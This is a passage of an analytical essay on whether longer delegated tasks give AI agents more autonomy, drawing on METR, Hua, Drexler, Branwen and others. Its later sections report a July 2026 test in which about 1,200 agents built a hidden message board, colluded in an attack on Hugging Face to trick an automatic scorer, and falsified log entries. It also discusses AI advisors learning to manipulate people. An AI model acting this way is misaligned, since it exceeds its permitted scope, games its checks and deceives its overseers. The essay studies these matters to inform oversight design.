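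The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the test results, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

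The assessment is therefore moderate evidence that AI can accelerate an organization's overall work. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is more hopeful than what Kwa's players experienced. One possible reason is that machines can measure progress on well-defined tasks more easily than the quality of a research report. However, METR estimated progress per month, not per human hour, and a company can make more progress in a month by hiring people. The result also doesn't separate the effect of longer tasks from that of better models or more agents running at once.

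### Longer tasks or better models

A better model makes longer delegations possible, but people may keep giving it the same tasks. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examines whether the amount of finished work changed when users lost access to Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, a US export control directive cut off everyone's access for 19 days. Most users moved to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test that uses problems from real programs.

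Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than without it (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also followed developers who switched to newer models at other times. Over six upgrades, the number of pull requests they merged per week rose by 2.4% relative to developers who did not switch (interval −4.9% to 10.2%).

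These results do not rule out a useful gain. Before the upgrades, developers already merged about 95% of their pull requests within a week, which left little room for improvement. The weekly number of pull requests had more room to rise, but a developer could get more done without raising it by putting more work into each one.

But Hua found no sign that people were doing this. After the upgrades, pull requests did not have longer descriptions, mention more files or add new features more often. Hua thinks this is because developers mostly delegate tasks that the older model could already do. That fits Claude Code's records, in which the typical turn hardly lengthened as models improved. It could also explain why METR's participants benefited from Fable 5, since METR gave them a task on which there was still room to do better. They were also comparing Fable 5 with an older model than Hua's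 developers were.

The table shows how far each study can separate the effect of longer tasks from other changes.

| Study | What changed | What happened to task length |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot | The model | Everyone had the same task |
| Hua | The model | Developers chose it, with no sign of an increase |
| Hong | The model | Epoch chose the tasks |
| He and colleagues | Use of AI tools and experience with them | Developers chose it, and pull requests grew larger |
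| Demirer and colleagues | The generation of tool | It probably rose with each generation |
| Kwa's game | The imagined horizon and speed of the agents | It rose, but only in the game |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Everything that changed at the company over time | METR did not isolate its effect |

None of these studies changed task length while keeping the model and the people the same. Demirer and colleagues come closest with real work, comparing tools that range from autocomplete, which finishes a few lines, to autonomous agents, which can carry out a whole request. In their figures, going from autocomplete to interactive agents raised commits by about 71%, but going on to autonomous agents raised them by only another 17%, even though that step probably lengthened unsupervised work the most. Better models arrived along with the newer tools, so even the 17% may not be due to longer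 tasks.

METR could test this directly by adapting its pilot. All participants would use the same model on the same forty-hour project, with half randomly assigned to delegate it in one-hour pieces and half in eight-hour pieces. METR would then count all human time, including review and repairs, until an independent reviewer accepted the result.

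## Longer delegation as an increase in autonomy

A longer task leaves more choices to the machine. How much this matters depends on which choices they are and whether the machine gets them because the task is long.

### What passes to the machine as a task grows

Suppose a person asks an AI system to rename a function in a program, then to fix a bug, and finally to spend a month improving the whole product.

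| Request | What the person has decided | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rename this function | Which function, and its new name | Whether to update comments and documentation that use the old name |
| Fix this bug | Which behaviour is wrong | Where the fault lies, whether to repair the cause or only block the symptom, which other code to change, when the bug is fixed |
| Improve this product over a month | Which product, and the deadline | What counts as better, which customers matter most, what to build or drop, when to spend money, when to release a new version |

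The machine chooses how to fix the bug, but in a month of improvements it also chooses goals, such as which customers the product is for. It gets that choice because the request leaves the goals open, not because the work takes longer. A person who instead asked for a month's work on making the search page load in under a second, without changing its results, would still have decided what the work is for. A short task can also leave the machine a lot to decide. "Close any customer accounts that look fraudulent" might take ten minutes, but the machine would be choosing which customers lose their accounts.

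### Four things that grow together

Long tasks tend to come with more freedom to choose how the work is done, more access to tools and accounts, and longer-lasting goals and memory, although a long task requires only some of these.

Longer delegation does require letting agents decide how to do the work, because no instruction covers everything and answering each question takes human time. But agents can have a great deal of discretion over the method without changing the goal. In the Fermat project, they chose their own route through about 29,500 intermediate theorems, while the theorem they had to prove never changed.

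The access an agent needs depends on what its task is about. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate autonomy, the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator might run unsupervised in the background indefinitely, while an agent with many tools might ask its user for feedback before it acts. A month's work on the search page needs a copy of the program and a way to time it, but not the customer database or the company's credit card. People may still grant more access than a long task needs, because an agent that lacks a password has to stop and ask. Granting access one stage at a time avoids the excess but takes a few more human decisions.

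A month-long task also needs its goal and a record of progress to last for the month, but no longer. A series of short runs can do the task, with each run starting from notes that the previous one left. People can read, change or delete those notes. Keeping every run short is little protection by itself, because the notes can carry a goal from one run to the next.

### Drexler's bounded tasks

Many fears about advanced AI concern goals with no end point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, because almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that continues to exist, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes more intelligent, develops better technology and acquires more resources.

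Drexler replies that this applies to agents whose goals concern the future in a broad way. A translation system, however intelligent, has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. Pursuing long-term power would waste effort on a task of limited scope and duration, and training for efficiency would tend to remove such behaviour. Drexler thinks this also holds when the task is part of a broad, long-term problem.

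He says the objectives of ordinary engineering projects are limited in purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. A month-long task can have all four limits, but the instruction "Improve this product over a month" sets only a deadline. The person could instead ask for a search page that loads in under a second, allow changes only to a test copy of the program, set a computing budget of $2,000, and forbid the system from contacting customers or releasing anything.

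Drexler's largest example is curing cancer. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, had warned that a superintelligent system given this task might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that nobody needs to give the whole task to one system. Different systems could develop techniques, run experiments and model cells. People would allocate the money, and regulators, physicians and patients would keep their usual roles.

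This answer fits long delegation only in part. If people divide the research among the systems, they can see and redirect what passes between the systems, but they also make many more decisions. If a person gives one instruction and the machine divides the research, the person avoids those decisions but may no longer see the separate parts. Drexler's safeguards would then have to work inside a single delegation, for example through separate budgets for each part and independent systems that check one another.

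Drexler also accepts that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Services working together might start to behave like an agent with goals nobody intended. People might also deliberately build systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, which he considers an especially difficult problem.

### Why systems that choose their own actions do better

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues against relying on "tool AIs", which recommend actions for people to carry out. He argues that they are slower than agents that act for themselves, and he expects them to be less intelligent too. A system that chooses which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think can learn more from the same resources. Similarly, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one whose size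 the researchers fixed beforehand.

He also argues that an agent can do anything a tool can do, because it can always restrict itself to giving advice. Given enough experience to learn when acting helps, the agent should perform at least as well as the tool, and better wherever acting is useful. This argument leaves out the effort of supervising the two systems and the damage each could do, so a tool could still be the better choice for some work.

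Branwen also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare openings.

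Branwen's arguments are strong against having a person approve every step, but much weaker against Drexler's bounded services. The chess programs took over the choice of moves without changing the aim of the game. An agent working on the search page can likewise run its own experiments without deciding what the product is for. Drexler can therefore accept most of Branwen's case for longer delegation.

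They differ more about where the pressure stops. Branwen expects people to keep removing themselves from decisions, citing the US military, which had promised to keep a person in every decision to use lethal force. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would audit only afterwards. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, adds that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. If this is right, a system could pursue even a bounded task by means its user never considered.

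### Risk and the control people give up

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people increase as they give up more control. Their scale of autonomy measures how much of a program's behaviour an AI model determines. At the lowest level the model only produces text. At higher levels it chooses between paths, picks tools, and decides whether to continue. A "fully autonomous" agent writes and runs new code beyond the limits its developers set.

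An agent's level on this scale does not depend on how long it runs. An agent that writes and runs unrestricted code for a minute is at the top level, while one that spends a month choosing among a fixed set of tools is below it. Other scales use different criteria. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of these scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

Mitchell and her colleagues reviewed products, industry surveys and research, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values. They judged that greater autonomy increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. For other values, such as efficiency, they found that both benefits and risks can grow. They saw no clear benefit in full autonomy and recommended systems that leave people some control.

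The analysis consists of reasoned judgements and includes no count of how often agents at each level cause harm. Its clearest argument is that developers can block an agent from communicating with outsiders as long as they control which code it can run, but an agent that writes its own code may find a route they did not foresee.

The risk of a long task should also be compared with the risk of doing the same work in short tasks. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of seriously overstepping its limits in each hour of work. A 160-hour task then carries a 1.6% risk, and so do 160 one-hour tasks combined. The long task is more dangerous only if checks between the short ones would have prevented or limited the damage, or if agents behave worse in long runs.

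### Where long tasks fall among the levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An *operator* plans the work and asks the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* deals only with obstacles and consequential actions, and an *observer* can watch the agent and switch it off but cannot redirect it.

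"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats an agent's level of autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. The same agent could rename a function with its user as an observer and spend a month on a product with its user as a consultant. But a long delegation rules out the user as an operator, since someone who plans every step has not delegated the task. It also leaves little room for the user as a collaborator, who does part of the work. Long tasks therefore mostly belong to the top three levels.

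The difference in human time between those three can be fairly small. Suppose the month's work has a task length of 160 hours, and the instruction and final review take five hours at every level. The table adds the time a person spends during the run and, for comparison, includes an operator who approves every action.

| Role | Human involvement during the run | Total human time | Work per human hour |
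|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Approves 16,000 actions at 5 seconds each | 27 hours | 6 |
| Consultant | Talks to the agent for 15 minutes after every 8 hours of task length | 10 hours | 16 |
| Approver | Approves eight consequential actions at 5 minutes each | 5 hours 40 minutes | 28 |
| Observer | Can watch, but does not | 5 hours | 32 |

In this invented example, someone who still discusses the work 20 times can get most of the gain over step-by-step approval. Moving from consultant to observer then at most doubles the work done per human hour. The real difference may be smaller, because a person who has followed the work should need less time for the final review than one who has lost the context.

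The autonomy level is also a poor guide to how carefully people use their powers. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and approve whatever the agent proposes. They conclude that an agent that needs a single simple approval before it can earn money carries similar risks to one that can earn money by itself.

### The power to intervene

Supporters of longer delegation can reply that people can stay in control without approving each step, as long as they can stop or redirect the work. Experienced Claude Code users already work somewhat like this. But being able to stop a run helps only if somebody notices a problem, understands it and acts before the damage is done.

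In a July 2026 test, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on exercises in exploiting software flaws and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how an automatic scorer would judge their work so that they could trick it into passing them. Agents joined despite recognizing that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

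OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so its power to shut them down gave no protection at the time. The agents set up their main message board on the evening of 8 July and began the attack on 11 July. Someone who read and understood the messages on 9 or 10 July could have stopped the agents before they attacked, but a review of the finished results would have come too late.

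Reading the records afterwards was also difficult. The investigators had about 1,300 long transcripts and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse them, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. These were small, easily noticed tests, and the falsified entries were mostly meant to deceive the scorer, not people. But the same technique could mislead a person who relies only on the agent's log.

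The incident also weakens Drexler's argument that bounded tasks remove the reasons for seeking resources. Each agent had a narrow exercise to complete, yet many sought information, credentials and help far outside it. Limiting a task's goal does not by itself limit the means an agent uses to reach it. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that some agents even risked failing their own exercises to help the group. Cotra was surprised by how often agents helped one another without any benefit to their own task.

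Drexler had thought AI systems more likely to collude when they are similar, when they can observe one another's actions over many rounds, and when a few refusals cannot stop the plan. The incident fits these conditions well. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, writes that one internal model was responsible for most of the activity. At least one agent recognized the attack as malicious and refused to take part, but the others continued. Drexler also expected collusion to be harder among large numbers of systems, but about 1,200 agents colluded in this incident.

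### Whether length was the cause

METR's investigation did not compare long runs with short ones, so it can't show whether shorter runs would have prevented the attack. The agents needed time to organize, and the attack didn't begin until the third day after their first message. But much of the misconduct started early. Greenblatt reports that agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours. Some agents that OpenAI started on 10 and 11 July also joined the message board without first running for several days.

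The agents' joint projects also outlasted individual runs. The agent that founded the message board passed its research to another agent, which had the same exercise and a larger budget and went on to coordinate much of the group's work. Limiting each run to a few hours might not have stopped these projects as long as new agents could read the old messages. Clearing the shared records between runs, or truly isolating the agents, would have addressed this more directly.

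Several other causes are at least as plausible as length. Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents that began to cheat had exercises that were impossible to complete as intended. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argues that the test itself was a significant cause. Its instructions were to hack, and many agents had no honest way to succeed. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would examine how they had reached their answers. The main model was unusually persistent, and nobody was watching closely enough to interrupt it.

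METR's investigators had agreed with OpenAI on a limited set of questions, which did not include how effective the company's safeguards were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in July METR had called for deeper investigations of serious incidents, including of how an agent's motives arise from its training and the conditions in which it runs. Such an investigation could separate the effect of task length from that of other factors.

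METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) measures the danger more directly than running time does. It rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and by what it did to hide this. A company could count such incidents per hour of task length as it gives agents longer tasks. If the rate rose, that would be a reason to shorten the tasks. A steady rate would suggest that long runs do not make the agents behave worse.

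### The dilemma for directed services

People who prefer AI services to agents with their own goals want to decide what the work is for, limit its effects and correct it when it goes wrong. If services can compete only by taking on longer tasks, they may lose these advantages.

There is a good case that longer delegated tasks will give machines more autonomy. A person who asks for a month of improvements has already let the machine choose many of the goals. Supervision also tends to weaken as runs get longer, and the July incident shows that agents can ignore the limits of a narrow task. Competition adds pressure at every stage to reduce human involvement. In the earlier example, a machine ten times as fast as a person does the 160 hours of work in 16 hours. If it waits while a consultant spends ten hours directing and reviewing, the job takes 26 hours, so a rival with no human involvement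 is about 1.6 times as fast. With a machine a hundred times as fast as a person, the job takes 11.6 hours with the consultant and 1.6 hours without, so the rival is about seven times as fast.

The counterargument is that most of the gain comes from giving up control over how work is done. A firm can let a system choose every experiment and every line of code while people still choose the product, the budget and the customers. These larger choices are less frequent, and Drexler argues that their quality matters more than their speed. A system that could make excellent strategic decisions could also suggest several excellent options, and a person in a hurry could choose one in minutes. People can also approve a strategy in advance that includes very fast responses, as governments do with nuclear weapons.

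A person who chooses from a machine's list of options stays in charge only if the machine presents the options honestly. Drexler warns that a system trained to bring about results will learn to manipulate the people it advises, since its advice has no effect unless they follow it. He recommends judging advice by how well it would work if followed, which removes the reward for persuasion. But he admits that competition may favour advice that people like over advice that is good for them.

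The case for longer delegation is stronger when people can say in advance what result they want. They can do this for the search page, so a month-long run leaves them in charge of what matters. The result they want for the product as a whole is probably too hard to specify in advance, and a single month-long delegation would give up much of what made a directed service attractive. They could instead ask for a short study of possible improvements, choose among them, and delegate the chosen ones as long tasks.

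The limits also have to work even if the agent tries to get around them. Telling an agent not to contact outsiders is a much weaker limit than giving it no way to contact them. A person or a reliable monitor has to check the agent's work often enough to stop a serious mistake, which may mean before every payment if the agent has access to a company's bank account. If a task needs so much access that no one can check it in time, making it longer gives up control that people cannot easily get back.

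Even a well-run service may lose to a rival that accepts more risk, so a firm that wants to keep people in charge may need rules that also bind its competitors. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its tools and surroundings. A new tool or setting could require a new certificate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses their levels to classify companies' internal agents, with stricter controls at higher levels. A rule based on these levels could allow month-long tasks if the agent regularly consults people, but forbid the same tasks if people can only observe.
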